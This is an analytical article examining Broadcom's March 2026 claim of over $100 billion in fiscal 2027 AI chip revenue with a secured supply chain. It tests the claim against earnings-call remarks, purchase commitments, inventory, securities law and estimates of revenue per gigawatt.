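# Broadcom's Claim to Have Secured the Supply for $100 Billion of AI Chips in 2027

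## What Broadcom said in March 2026, and what goes into an AI chip

Broadcom is an American company that designs semiconductors and sells software for running large computer systems. Most of its recent growth comes from AI chips, which it develops with a few very large customers. On 4 March 2026 its chief executive, Hock Tan, told stock analysts on a conference call that Broadcom had "line of sight" to more than $100 billion of AI revenue in 2027 from "chips, just chips." He added, "We have also secured the supply chain required to achieve this." SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom's AI chip business jumps 106%* (2026) reported both statements the same day.

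The second claim matters as much as the first because Broadcom owns few of the factories that make these chips. A revenue forecast of this size therefore depends on what other companies will manufacture for it, and when.

Tan was forecasting that AI chips alone would bring in over 50% more in 2027 than the whole company had two years earlier. Broadcom's total revenue in fiscal 2025, including software, was $63.9 billion. Tan had put AI revenue for that year at $20 billion on the December call, transcribed in AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). In its results on the day of the forecast, Broadcom (2026) reported AI revenue of $8.4 billion for the quarter that ended on 1 February, 106% more than a year earlier, and forecast $10.7 billion for the next quarter. Four quarters at the February level would bring in about $34 billion.

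"Line of sight" is a looser term than "orders." Executives use it for a result they believe they can trace to known customers and their plans. In December, Tan had reported $73 billion of AI orders for delivery over the following 18 months. Harlan Sur, an analyst at JPMorgan, later estimated that fiscal 2026 would use up 80% or more of that backlog, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). If he was right, no more than about $15 billion of the December orders remained for 2027. The rest of the $100 billion had to come from orders customers placed after December or had yet to place when Tan spoke.

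### What the $100 billion counts

The largest item is the XPU, Broadcom's word for an AI accelerator that it designs with and for one customer. An accelerator is a processor that does the heavy arithmetic of training or running an AI model. The better-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and others sell to many customers. Google develops its custom accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), with Broadcom.

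Accelerators work in clusters of thousands, and the chips that connect them make up most of the rest. Switch chips direct data from one accelerator to another. Digital signal processors prepare data to travel over optical fiber and recover it at the other end. CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success* (2026) quotes Tan naming XPUs, switch chips and signal processors when he explained the figure. Broadcom also counts lasers and several smaller networking parts as AI products.

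Networking made up a third of Broadcom's AI revenue in the February quarter and almost 40% in the next. Tan said in June that the share probably wouldn't go above 40%, and that about 30% was more likely over time. At 30%, a $100 billion year would be roughly $70 billion of XPUs and $30 billion of networking. Some of that networking goes into GPU clusters, so part of the total does not depend on Broadcom's custom accelerators.

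Tan said "just chips" because analysts had spent months trying to work out how much of Broadcom's AI revenue would come from complete racks. A rack is a cabinet holding many accelerators and the ordinary processors, switches, power supplies, cabling and cooling that they need. In 2025 Broadcom took two orders, for $10 billion and $11 billion, to supply racks of Google's TPUs to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On the December call, Blayne Curtis of Jefferies asked whether Broadcom would deliver chips or racks. Tan answered that it was "a system sale," with Broadcom responsible for the whole rack.

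The distinction matters because a company that sells a rack books the full price as revenue, including the parts it bought from others. Kirsten Spears, then Broadcom's chief financial officer, told analysts in December that rack sales would lower the gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods) for this reason. A hundred billion dollars of chips would contain far more Broadcom silicon than a hundred billion dollars of racks, and would earn more profit. Tan's forecast excluded racks, which makes it more impressive but also makes the supply harder to secure, because that many chips would require more wafers.

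Some doubt remained because Broadcom's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for fiscal 2025, lists "racks and systems based on our XPUs" among its AI products. In June, Ross Seymore of Deutsche Bank asked whether the matter was settled. "No rack. It's all chips," Tan replied, and Spears agreed that Broadcom was only in the chip business. Neither explained on that call what had happened to the $21 billion of rack orders.

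Even a chips-only figure includes other companies' goods. An XPU leaves Broadcom with memory inside the package. Broadcom buys that memory and passes the cost through to the customer, and Spears compared the racks to this existing practice. Broadcom would therefore pay some of the $100 billion to memory makers.

### Broadcom's place between its customers and the factories

In March, Tan counted six XPU customers and named four of them: Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The other two are probably the Japanese technology company Fujitsu and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to CNBC reporting summarized in TrendForce's *Broadcom Reportedly Eyes $100B AI Chip Revenue in 2027* (2026). Unlike Google, Meta and OpenAI, Anthropic has no accelerator of its own in the program and uses Google's TPU.

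The customer knows its own AI models and decides what the chip should be good at, and Broadcom turns those requirements into a design that a factory can produce. Broadcom contributes circuits it has developed over many years, above all the SerDes, which sends data on and off a chip at very high speed. It also has experience in packaging and in bringing new chips into mass production. Tan stresses that last skill. He said in March that many teams can design a chip that works in a laboratory, but few can quickly produce 100,000 of them at an affordable defect rate.

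A GPU has to serve many buyers, so engineers adapt it to a particular model through software. A custom chip, or XPU, appeals to customers because it can have circuits for the operations their own models use most. Tan said in December that customers now often want separate versions for training and for inference (running a finished model), with different amounts of memory.

Some analysts doubt that the arrangement will last. Once a customer has learned enough, it could do more of the design itself and deal directly with the factories, which the industry calls customer-owned tooling. Vivek Arya of Bank of America raised this in December, and Tan dismissed it as "an overblown hypothesis." He argued that chip technology keeps advancing, Nvidia keeps improving, and an AI developer has better uses for its engineers. He has an obvious interest in that answer, though the number of customers was growing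 at the time.

Broadcom's *Form 10-K* describes "a variable, low-cost operating model" in which outside companies do most of the manufacturing. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, and the only one named in the filing is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest. Broadcom also uses TSMC for assembly and testing, along with Advanced Semiconductor Engineering, Foxconn, Amkor and Siliconware Precision. Consistent with this, Broadcom invested $250 million in property and equipment in the February quarter, on revenue of $19.3 billion.

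Broadcom does make many of its own lasers, using gallium arsenide and indium phosphide instead of silicon, and does most of this kind of production in the United States and Singapore. It is also building a plant in Singapore to bring part of its advanced packaging in-house. Tan gave security of supply and delivery as a reason for the project, along with cost.

Everything else comes from hundreds of suppliers. Broadcom generally buys from them by purchase order, and it acknowledges in its annual report that it cannot readily get some parts elsewhere because a replacement would take too long to design or approve. The press release of 4 March also lists dependence on contract manufacturers and on a limited number of suppliers among the risks to its forecasts. Companies include such warnings in every release, so this one is weak evidence against the claim Tan made that day. The warning does describe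 the business accurately, since Broadcom can order, reserve and pay in advance but cannot itself increase the foundry's output.

### From a design to a working accelerator

To design an accelerator, engineers at Broadcom and the customer decide what the chip will do, lay out billions of transistors, and send the finished layout to the foundry, a milestone called tape-out. The foundry uses the layout to make a set of masks, which work somewhat like photographic negatives.

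Production starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimeters across. Machines use light to project the pattern of each mask onto the disc, then etch, coat and treat the surface. Repeating these steps for every layer takes months. AI accelerators need leading-edge wafers, which the foundry processes with its newest methods. These methods have names such as "3-nanometer" and "2-nanometer," which identify a generation of technology and no longer refer to the size of any part of the chip.

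Next, the manufacturer tests the wafer and cuts it into separate chips, or dies. Accelerator dies are among the largest in the industry, so a wafer holds only a few dozen of the biggest ones, and defects ruin some of those. The share of dies that work is called the yield. A low yield limits supply just as a shortage of wafers does, because Broadcom needs more wafers to get the same number of good chips.

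A bare die needs memory very close by. AI models constantly move huge quantities of numbers in and out of memory, and an accelerator sits idle while it waits for them. To reduce the wait, accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of several memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. Specialized memory companies make HBM in their own factories, so it can run short even when the foundry has spare capacity.

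Advanced packaging connects the processor dies and memory stacks so closely that they work as one device. TSMC's main process for accelerators, called CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer with extremely fine wiring. This step has become more demanding because a single XPU now usually contains several processor dies. Tan said in June that new generations also add more memory and even general-purpose processor cores, which makes each chip more expensive and harder to build.

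The joined chips then go onto a substrate, a small layered board that connects their closely spaced contacts to the wider-spaced ones on an ordinary circuit board. Materials expand at different rates when heated, which can warp a large substrate and break its connections. Manufacturers reinforce the substrate with T-glass, a glass cloth that expands very little, to prevent this. Once the package passes a final test, it is a finished XPU that Broadcom can ship.

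Before the customer can use the XPU, other companies mount it on a circuit board, fit the boards into racks, and add power supplies and cooling. Copper cables usually connect the XPUs within a rack, while optical links, which contain lasers and signal processors, connect one rack to another. The racks go into a data center, which begins as a shell, a building with walls and a roof but no computing equipment. The data center also needs a grid connection or its own generators, as well as transformers and a cooling system to remove the heat.

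A finished package requires every input. A processor die cannot ship without its memory stacks and substrate. The scarcest part limits the number of accelerators that can be made, so a surplus of wafers does not make up for a shortage of glass cloth.

### Which of these steps Tan said he had secured

In his March remarks, Tan named leading-edge wafers, HBM and substrates as the components in short supply, and said Broadcom had "fully secured capacity of these components for 2026 through 2028." He added T-glass when analysts questioned him. All four go into the package that Broadcom sells, so the list is consistent with a forecast that counts only chips.

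Tan had been less firm in December, when Sur asked whether Broadcom had supply commitments for enough advanced wafers, packaging, substrates and HBM to fill all its orders. Tan called it "an interesting challenge." He said that Broadcom kept asking TSMC for more capacity and had met no constraint so far, but that time would tell.

The March list does not include advanced packaging as a separate item, although Sur had asked about it directly and Broadcom was building a plant partly to protect its supply of packaging. Tan may have counted packaging as part of what TSMC provides with the wafers, or he may have left it out because some of the capacity was still under construction.

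Tan did not claim to have secured electric power or buildings. In December he had said that Broadcom had a good grasp of the bottlenecks inside the rack, but that the powered shell, the transformers and the gas turbines started "to get beyond us." In June he said customers must arrange these themselves before they can take delivery. Leaving them out is reasonable for a company that sells only chips, since its revenue comes from shipments and not from data centers in operation. But it leaves the forecast exposed to delays that Broadcom cannot fix, because a customer without the power or space to run its accelerators has little reason to accept more. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports that by September Tan was publicly wondering whether customers would install the chips on time.

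### When "2027" begins and ends

Tan said only "2027" in March. In June he restated the forecast for fiscal year 2027, which runs from 2 November 2026 to 31 October 2027 because Broadcom's fiscal year ends on the Sunday closest to 31 October. Chips that Broadcom ships in the last two months of calendar 2027 will count toward fiscal 2028.

The two months matter more because Tan agreed in June that shipments in 2027 would lean toward the second half, so the final quarter, from August to October, is likely to be the largest. If a substrate delivery or a new chip design slips by six weeks near the end of that quarter, billions of dollars of revenue could move into the following year, even though every customer still gets its chips.

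The early cutoff also means suppliers must act sooner. Tan said Broadcom takes six months to a year to deliver an order, depending on the product. To ship in October 2027, an XPU therefore needs a firm order between October 2026 and April 2027, and its wafer must enter the foundry months before it ships. So much of the supply for fiscal 2027 was already in production, or close to it, when the year began.

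Broadcom will report its fiscal 2026 results on 9 December, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026). In September, the company expected AI revenue of $58 billion for fiscal 2026 and about $115 billion for fiscal 2027.

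## What "secured" means, and how the claim changed by September

"Secured" has no fixed meaning in the chip industry. A company may use the word for a signed contract for a stated number of wafers, or for a supplier's assurance that capacity will be available. In March, Broadcom mostly had promises from other companies. The worth of those promises depends on what each supplier has to do and what Broadcom gets if the supplier fails to deliver.

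### How a chip designer reserves supply

A chip designer usually starts by giving the foundry or memory maker a forecast of how much it expects to need over the next year or more, which it revises regularly. Suppliers use forecasts to plan their factories, but a forecast alone rarely binds either side. If parts run short, the supplier can sell them to another customer.

A purchase order is firmer because it states a quantity, a price and a delivery date, and a supplier that accepts it has to fill it. But most purchase orders cover only the months ahead, which makes them a poor way to reserve output for 2028. Suppliers can also deliver late or in part, and the contract may limit what they owe if they do.

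A buyer and a supplier can sign a multi-year agreement in which the supplier promises a minimum volume or a share of its capacity each year, and the buyer promises to order it. Some agreements fix the price. Others leave it for later negotiation, which protects the buyer against running out but not against paying more. These contracts commonly excuse the supplier when an earthquake, a war or an export ban stops production, and some let it divide reduced output among its customers.

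A supplier that has to build a new production line will often want a take-or-pay term, under which the buyer pays for an agreed minimum even if it no longer wants the goods. In return, the supplier reserves the capacity. The buyer carries most of the risk, because it has to pay for parts it cannot use if demand falls.

Buyers can also pay up front. The supplier credits a prepayment against later deliveries and normally has to return the balance if it does not deliver. However, a refund does not replace the missing parts, and a bankrupt supplier may be unable to pay it. Alternatively, the buyer can pay for machines in the supplier's factory and get first claim on their output. The buyer may still not get the expected supply if the machines arrive late or produce too many defects, and the arrangement relieves a shortage only at the production step those machines perform.

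The usual remedy for a broken supply contract is money, so Broadcom could win compensation from a late supplier and still have no accelerators to sell. Even a supplier that meets its contract may not provide enough working chips, because foundries generally sell processed wafers and the buyer bears the cost of a low yield.

### Why Broadcom moved early

Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's semiconductor business, said customers share their plans two to four years ahead. They have to, because a custom chip takes years to develop. By September, for example, Broadcom was shipping OpenAI's first accelerator, preparing the second for tape-out and developing a third. A designer that works this far ahead knows roughly how much memory and how large a substrate a future chip will need, and can approach suppliers before the chip exists.

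Tan added in June that customers, who also have to arrange power and buildings, had begun placing orders that they did not expect Broadcom to fill immediately. A short customer list also makes planning easier. In September, Tan said that wafers, substrates, memory and building sites could each become a bottleneck at different times, and that he was glad to have only six customers.

The weakness of this approach is that customers can change their plans. Nvidia takes less risk when it buys supply in advance, because it can offer unwanted GPUs to another buyer. Apart from the TPU, most of Broadcom's XPUs have no second buyer, so Broadcom has a strong reason to get firm commitments from customers before making them to suppliers.

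### The three statements

Tan made the supply claim on three earnings calls in 2026, and worded it differently each time.

| Call | What Tan described as secured | What he left open | Inventory at the end of the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Capacity for leading-edge wafers, HBM and substrates for 2026 through 2028 | Nothing within those years | $3.0 billion |
| June | Wafers and HBM for Broadcom's needs in 2026 and 2027 | 2028 and 2029 | $4.33 billion |
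| September | Supply for about $115 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028 | Demand above the 2027 figure | $4.5 billion |

Tan made the June statement in reply to Timothy Arcuri, a UBS analyst. Arcuri said that some competitors seemed able to produce $20 billion from nowhere and get more wafers, and asked whether Broadcom could also get extra wafers and HBM if a customer wanted them. According to MarketBeat, Tan answered that "getting supply is not just about dropping money," though he conceded that money does work. He said he was comfortable about 2026 and 2027 and was "working on 2028 and 2029 right now." When Arcuri pressed him on whether suppliers would provide more, Tan replied, "By and large, yes."

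Taken literally, this was a retreat from March, when Tan included 2028 among the years for which Broadcom had "fully secured" capacity. Three months later, he grouped 2028 with 2029 as years for which Broadcom was still securing supply. Either Broadcom had lost some of its 2028 supply, or Tan had overstated it in March.

But Arcuri had asked about additional supply, and Tan answered about Broadcom's "needs," which were growing. Later on the same call, Tan said that Broadcom could now see customer demand into 2028, whereas three months earlier it could see "pretty much 2027." If that is right, the 2028 capacity he had called fully secured in March can only have matched an early estimate. Once customers asked for more chips, Broadcom had to look for more capacity, even if it had lost none of what it had secured. On this reading, Tan's statements conflict only in their wording, though he could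 not have known in March that the 2028 supply was "fully" secured.

By September he was tying the claim to revenue. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes him as saying Broadcom had "secured the supply to again double AI revenue to approximately $115 billion" in 2027. He added, "Our demand actually exceeds this outlook, and we will work to improve supply." For 2028, he gave a figure of $230 billion and said Broadcom had secured the supply for that too.

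This wording is easier to check, because Broadcom will report its revenue, while nobody outside the company can count its reserved wafers. It is also more modest in one respect. In March, "secured" could have meant that Broadcom had enough parts to meet all its customers' demand, but in September it meant enough for a stated amount, with some demand left unmet.

Tan was less clear about what set that amount. In his prepared remarks, he implied that supply was the limit. But when Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked about bottlenecks, Tan said that Broadcom could "ship significantly more" and that he was worried about late installation. According to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the call with a Chinese translation, he also called $115 billion a conservative figure that he would raise if Broadcom could expand its supply chain. The figure probably reflects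 limits on both supply and installation, so it does not directly measure how many parts Broadcom has reserved. Broadcom may have reserved somewhat more than $115 billion of chips would require.

He also acknowledged on that call that one of the bottlenecks remained. Broadcom's own substrate plant in Singapore was due to start work in fiscal 2027, and Tan expected it to address "a key part" of the problem. If the secured supply includes that plant's output, part of that supply depends on a factory that had not yet started production.

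### What Broadcom had signed

Broadcom's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are one way to test these statements. Each quarterly report includes a table of purchase commitments. Broadcom counts only commitments that are unconditional and legally binding on it, and that specify a fixed or minimum quantity, a price provision and approximate timing. It leaves out agreements that it can cancel without penalty and commitments with a year or less to run.

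In the table for 1 February 2026, a month before Tan spoke of "fully secured" capacity, Broadcom listed $54 million, including $12 million for fiscal 2027 and $10 million for fiscal 2028. Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended on 3 May shows $128.1 billion, made up of $55.2 billion for fiscal 2027 and $72.9 billion for fiscal 2028.

Most of Broadcom's ordinary buying evidently falls outside the definition used for the February figure, because the orders are short-term or Broadcom can cancel them. The table gave $28 million for the rest of fiscal 2026, yet the chips that Broadcom sold in the next quarter alone cost it about $4.6 billion.

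That explanation works less well for 2028. A binding order for delivery in fiscal 2028 would have had well over a year to run in February, so Broadcom would have had to list it. The table shows only $10 million for that year, which implies that Broadcom had practically no unconditional contracts for it on 1 February. It could have signed some before the call on 4 March, but the same report's section on events after the quarter mentions only a dividend. More likely, the March claim about 2028 rested on weaker commitments, such as reserved capacity without a final price or quantity, or agreements that Broadcom could still leave.

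The May figure, however, is strong evidence that Broadcom did not retreat in June. When Tan said he was working on 2028, Broadcom had already committed to buying more for that year than for 2027. Loose speech and a rising target explain his words better than a loss of supply does. Together, the two filings suggest that Broadcom's position improved between March and June, even though Tan described it more cautiously.

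Broadcom took on these obligations in the same quarter it signed a long-term contract to supply custom AI accelerators. It did not link the two in its report, but the timing is consistent with Broadcom committing to suppliers only after a customer has signed.

#### Is $128 billion enough?

A rough calculation shows how the commitments compare with the forecast. Amie Thuener, who became chief financial officer in June, put the gross margin of Broadcom's semiconductor business at about 67% for the quarter that ended in August. At that margin, $115 billion of chips would cost Broadcom about $38 billion to buy and make, and $230 billion would cost about $76 billion. The cost is probably higher, because XPUs have lower margins than Broadcom's other chips and contain more memory with each generation. At a margin of 50%, the chips for the two years would cost about $58 billion and $115 billion,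 respectively.

The $55.2 billion that Broadcom had committed for fiscal 2027 would cover nearly all of that year's cost, even at the lower margin. The $72.9 billion for fiscal 2028 would cover between 63% and 96% of that year's cost. Broadcom had signed these contracts by early May, four months before it gave the $230 billion forecast, so it had time to add to them. On this evidence, the scale of the September claim is plausible.

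However, the 2027 figure may overstate the chip supply. On 8 June, Broadcom arranged for an investor partner to take over some agreements to buy complete AI racks. If Broadcom already held those agreements on 3 May, it may have counted them among its purchase commitments. The first financing under the arrangement was worth $35 billion, so the racks could account for a large part of the $55.2 billion. The racks are less likely to have affected the 2028 figure, because that financing was for a deployment already under way by September.

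Broadcom's table also doesn't break the total down by supplier or component, so the company could have committed tens of billions of dollars to memory and wafers and still be short of substrates. Most importantly, the definition covers only what Broadcom must buy. The suppliers presumably agreed to matching obligations to deliver, but Broadcom has not published the terms that would show how strict those obligations are.

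Broadcom took a large risk by making these commitments. On 3 May it had $19.6 billion in cash, less than a sixth of what it had promised to spend. Its free cash flow of $10.3 billion that quarter makes the commitments manageable as long as customers take the chips. Broadcom warns in the same report that some large customers delay orders, and that the timing of AI deployments can magnify the swings in its revenue. It separately warns that it might fail to adjust its manufacturing and supply chain to customer demand. It could now end up with too many parts as well as too few.

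### Cash paid in advance, and goods in stock

Broadcom seems to have reserved this supply mostly by promising to buy, not by paying early. Its prepaid expenses rose from $518 million in November 2025 to $1.14 billion in May 2026, and part of that was tax. Longer-term prepayments could appear among its other long-term assets, which came to about $3.5 billion excluding sums due under customer contracts. Even if both items consisted entirely of prepayments to suppliers, which is very unlikely, they would equal less than 4% of the purchase commitments.

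There is also little sign that Broadcom had bought machines for its suppliers. All its property and equipment, including its own factories, totaled $2.8 billion in May, and it had spent only $231 million on such assets that quarter. It planned to spend $1.4 billion in the quarter ending 1 November, but Kawwas linked the increase to Broadcom's own substrate and laser plants.

Suppliers may have accepted a signed commitment from Broadcom without payment up front because the company generates so much cash. But a memory maker deciding whether to build another factory might prefer a customer that pays up front. Broadcom may have to offer more than a promise to buy if several buyers compete for the same output in 2028.

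Inventory is a different kind of evidence, because Broadcom already owns the goods. It almost doubled, from $2.27 billion in November to $4.33 billion in May, and Broadcom attributed the rise mainly to custom accelerators it expected to ship. Finished goods grew fastest, from $682 million to $1.86 billion. Broadcom was evidently preparing for deliveries, rather than holding chips that customers weren't collecting, because its AI revenue grew by 54% in the following quarter.

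Broadcom (2026) reported inventory of $4.52 billion at 2 August, slightly more than in May, but sales had grown much faster. In June, Spears had said that Broadcom held enough stock for 86 days, up from 68 a quarter earlier. Dividing inventory by the semiconductor division's cost of sales reproduces her figure, and the same calculation for August gives about 60 days.

These inventory figures reveal little about supply for the whole of fiscal 2027. Two months of stock can cover a late shipment of substrates, but not a year of missing wafers. Inventory also excludes goods that suppliers still own, which may include wafers still being processed at the foundry. A company preparing to grow would be expected to increase its inventory whether or not it had secured any supply for 2028.

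### What the law requires of such a claim

American law treats forecasts leniently to encourage companies to make them. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, and Broadcom cites the two relevant sections of securities law in its results releases. Investors generally cannot win a private lawsuit over an incorrect forecast if the company identified it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. Even if the warnings were inadequate, investors must prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false or misleading. A company can protect spoken forecasts by referring listeners to written warnings, as Ji Yoo, Broadcom's head of investor relations, did at the start of the June and September calls. The safe harbor does not prevent the SEC from bringing its own case.

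The safe harbor covers statements about the future. "More than $100 billion in 2027" is clearly a forecast, while "We have also secured the supply chain" describes something Broadcom had already done. Courts can separate the two parts of a mixed statement. The federal appeals court that covers California, where Broadcom is based, held in 2017 that the safe harbor does not protect statements of present or past fact just because a forecast accompanies them.

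Tan therefore could not have invented supply contracts without legal risk, which gives his claim some weight, but "secured" is so vague that the weight is limited. An investor who sued would have to prove what Tan meant, that it was untrue when he said it, and that he knew this or recklessly ignored it. It would probably not be enough to show that a supplier had reserved capacity in good faith and later failed to deliver it, or that revenue fell short, which could have many other causes.

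The purchase commitments deserve more trust than the remarks on the calls. Broadcom reports them as existing obligations under a written definition, and its chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each quarterly report. An outside auditor examines the annual figures in more depth than the quarterly ones.

Broadcom also disclaims any obligation to update its forecasts unless the law requires it. Thuener said in September that the company did not intend to revise the $115 billion and $230 billion figures each quarter, so if Tan does not mention them on 9 December, that will not mean Broadcom has withdrawn them. The annual report for fiscal 2026 should be more informative, because it will list purchase commitments as of 1 November. A smaller figure for fiscal 2027 would not necessarily mean that Broadcom had canceled anything, because the table leaves out contracts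 with a year or less to run, including those that end in fiscal 2027.

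## How many gigawatts and chips $100 billion stands for

Tan forecasts in dollars, but his customers plan in gigawatts, and his suppliers need to know how many chips to build. To convert between these, an outsider needs to know Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt and the number of accelerators in a gigawatt. Tan has given conflicting figures for revenue per gigawatt. Google's published information about its TPUs is the best starting point for estimating the number of accelerators.

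A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A gigawatt of compute is enough AI hardware to draw that much power. Tan hasn't specified whether his figures include cooling and other building loads, which might use a tenth of the total.

### Gigawatts by customer

Tan discussed gigawatts on all three calls. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the March figure for Anthropic, and the June and September figures come from the MarketBeat and StatementDog transcripts. Entries in the table are Tan's own statements unless marked as inferred.

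| Customer | March, for 2027 | June, for 2027 | September, for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 3 GW | 5 GW "beginning in 2027" | 5 GW |
| OpenAI | More than 1 GW | 1.3 GW, under contract | 1.3 GW |
| Meta | Several GW, in 2027 and beyond | 3 GW through 2028, with delivery of the first 1 GW starting in the second half of 2027 | 3 GW through 2028 |
| Google | No figure | No figure | No figure |
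| Two unnamed customers | No figure | No figure, but $6 billion of orders | No figure |
| Total | Close to 10 GW | About 10 GW | About 10 GW (inferred by an analyst) |
| Left for Google, Meta and the unnamed customers (inferred) | Less than 6 GW | At least 3.7 GW | About 3.7 GW |

Anthropic's figure rose from more than 3 gigawatts to 5, yet the total stayed at about 10 gigawatts. Either Tan now expected less from the other customers, or the total was a round number he hadn't updated. The wording about Anthropic also became firmer. In June, the 5 gigawatts were due to begin in 2027 and could have stretched over several years. In September, Tan expected Anthropic to deploy all 5 in 2027.

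Meta will probably account for less than 1 gigawatt of the year's total, because delivery of its first order starts only in the second half. That leaves around 3 gigawatts for Google and the two unnamed customers. This is consistent with Tan's expectation that Anthropic will overtake Google as the largest XPU customer in 2027. He described Google's purchases only in dollars, as "multi-tens of billions of dollars" of TPUs a year, which means at least $20 billion.

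### Revenue per gigawatt

In March, Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, estimated that Broadcom would earn about $20 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, ten gigawatts would bring in $200 billion, twice Tan's forecast.

Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen pointed out the same mismatch in June. He recalled that Tan had spoken of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, and that the value varied by project. Tan replied that Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt would rise with each generation of chips, which makes the mismatch harder to explain.

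In September, Rasgon used the new outlook to estimate the dollars per gigawatt. Dividing $115 billion by 10 gigawatts gives $11.5 billion per gigawatt, as does dividing the 2028 outlook of $230 billion by his count of 20 gigawatts. He said competitors had suggested about $40 billion. Tan did not dispute the lower figure. He told Rasgon, "you made my point exactly," and said an XPU cost less than half as much as a GPU.

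Later on the same call, Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho asked how revenue per gigawatt would change. This time Tan put it at $20 billion to $30 billion and expected it to stay there. He explained that newer chips cost more but also use more power, so fewer fit into a gigawatt. His answers to Rasgon and Rakesh can both be true only if Broadcom ships far less than 10 gigawatts in fiscal 2027.

| Revenue per gigawatt | Where the figure comes from | Gigawatts in $100 billion | Gigawatts in $115 billion |
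|---|---|---|---|
| $11.5 billion | The September outlook divided by 10 GW | 8.7 | 10 |
| $15 billion | Lower end of the range Buchalter recalled | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| $20 billion | Rasgon's March estimate, and the lower end of Tan's September range | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| $30 billion | Upper end of Tan's September range | 3.3 | 3.8 |

#### What could explain the gap

Tan says he based the revenue outlook on what he thinks will ship, rather than on all the gigawatts customers want. He told Rasgon that customers' plans for 2027 and 2028 added up to 30 gigawatts, but not all of that had to be deployed within those two fiscal years. The buildings have to be ready first, and he had "conservatively" judged that the amount would be "somewhat less."

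Broadcom's outlook for the two years totals $345 billion. At $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, that would buy 11.5 to 17 gigawatts, or about 40% to 60% of what the customers plan. If Tan meant only somewhat less than 30 gigawatts, say 25, the revenue would be about $14 billion per gigawatt, which is below that range.

The difference between calendar and fiscal years explains little. Suppose Tan's 10 gigawatts are shipments in calendar 2027, and monthly shipments double over a year. Fiscal 2027 includes November and December 2026 instead of the last two months of 2027, when shipments would be twice as large, so it would contain about 9 gigawatts. Revenue per gigawatt would rise only from $11.5 billion to about $13 billion. Even this difference could disappear if he meant hardware that customers switch on in calendar 2027, because Broadcom ships the chips some time earlier.

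Price differences between customers could explain more. A customer that supplies more of its own design, or wants less memory in the package, would pay Broadcom less per gigawatt. But the two customers with published figures are so large that their prices can't be far above the average if all their hardware ships on time. At $20 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's 5 gigawatts and OpenAI's 1.3 would bring in $126 billion, more than the whole outlook even without any sales to Google.

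Networking widens the gap because some of Broadcom's networking equipment goes into clusters without XPUs, so part of the $115 billion is unrelated to the 10 gigawatts. In September, Charlie Kawwas said companies without Broadcom XPUs were also using its Tomahawk 6 switch. Broadcom does not publish the size of these sales. If they made up half of its AI networking revenue, they would come to about $15 billion in fiscal 2027, and the XPU customers would pay only about $10 billion per gigawatt.

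After $15 billion for networking sold elsewhere and at least $20 billion for Google, at most about $80 billion remains for the other five customers. Even if all of that came from Anthropic and OpenAI, Broadcom would receive less than $13 billion for each of their 6.3 gigawatts. At $20 billion per gigawatt, $80 billion would cover only 4 gigawatts. So either these two customers pay much less per gigawatt than Tan told Rakesh, or more than a third of the hardware they plan for 2027 will ship after October.

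#### Which figure is more likely

A financing deal in June suggests that $11.5 billion per gigawatt is too low. Investors put up $35 billion for a 1-gigawatt deployment for Anthropic. That sum pays for complete racks, including parts that Broadcom doesn't make. At $11.5 billion, Broadcom's chips would account for only about a third of it, which seems low for the most expensive components. At $20 billion, they would account for 57%. The comparison is loose because the $35 billion may also cover financing costs and other companies' profits.

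Fiscal 2026 revenue also suggests a higher figure. At $11.5 billion per gigawatt, the expected $58 billion would represent 5 gigawatts. Anthropic was due to receive about 1 gigawatt in 2026, and OpenAI and Meta were only starting, so Google would have taken most of the other 4. Only about 3 gigawatts remain for Google and the two unnamed customers in 2027, so Google's purchases would have to shrink. However, Tan said in June that Broadcom's business with Google would grow.

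The top of Tan's range looks less likely. At $30 billion per gigawatt, Broadcom would ship less than 4 gigawatts in fiscal 2027, but in June, about three months before he gave that range, Tan said a plan to ship 10 gigawatts in 2027 was intact. A figure between $15 billion and $20 billion per gigawatt fits the evidence best. It implies that $100 billion stands for about 5 to 7 gigawatts, and $115 billion for about 6 to 8. The rest of the 10 gigawatts would ship later.

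### How much of the money is for accelerators

In the quarter that ended in August, XPUs made up 73% of Broadcom's AI revenue, or about $12.2 billion, and networking made up the other 27%, or about $4.5 billion. The networking share had fallen from almost 40% in the previous quarter, when Tan said that sales to clusters without XPUs had been unusually strong.

At the August split, $100 billion would include $73 billion of XPUs, and $115 billion would include $84 billion. Tan said in September that he expected networking to grow as fast as XPUs over the next few years, so the split may not change much. If networking returned to 40% of the total, the $115 billion would include only $69 billion of XPUs. Broadcom would then need almost a fifth fewer XPUs to reach its revenue target, but more switches, signal processors and lasers.

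### How many accelerators

Google announced in 2025 that a full cluster of 9,216 Ironwood chips, its seventh-generation TPU, draws nearly 10 megawatts. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per chip, or 920,000 chips per gigawatt. Google's October 2025 agreement with Anthropic suggests a similar ratio, since it covered up to a million TPUs and well over a gigawatt of capacity.

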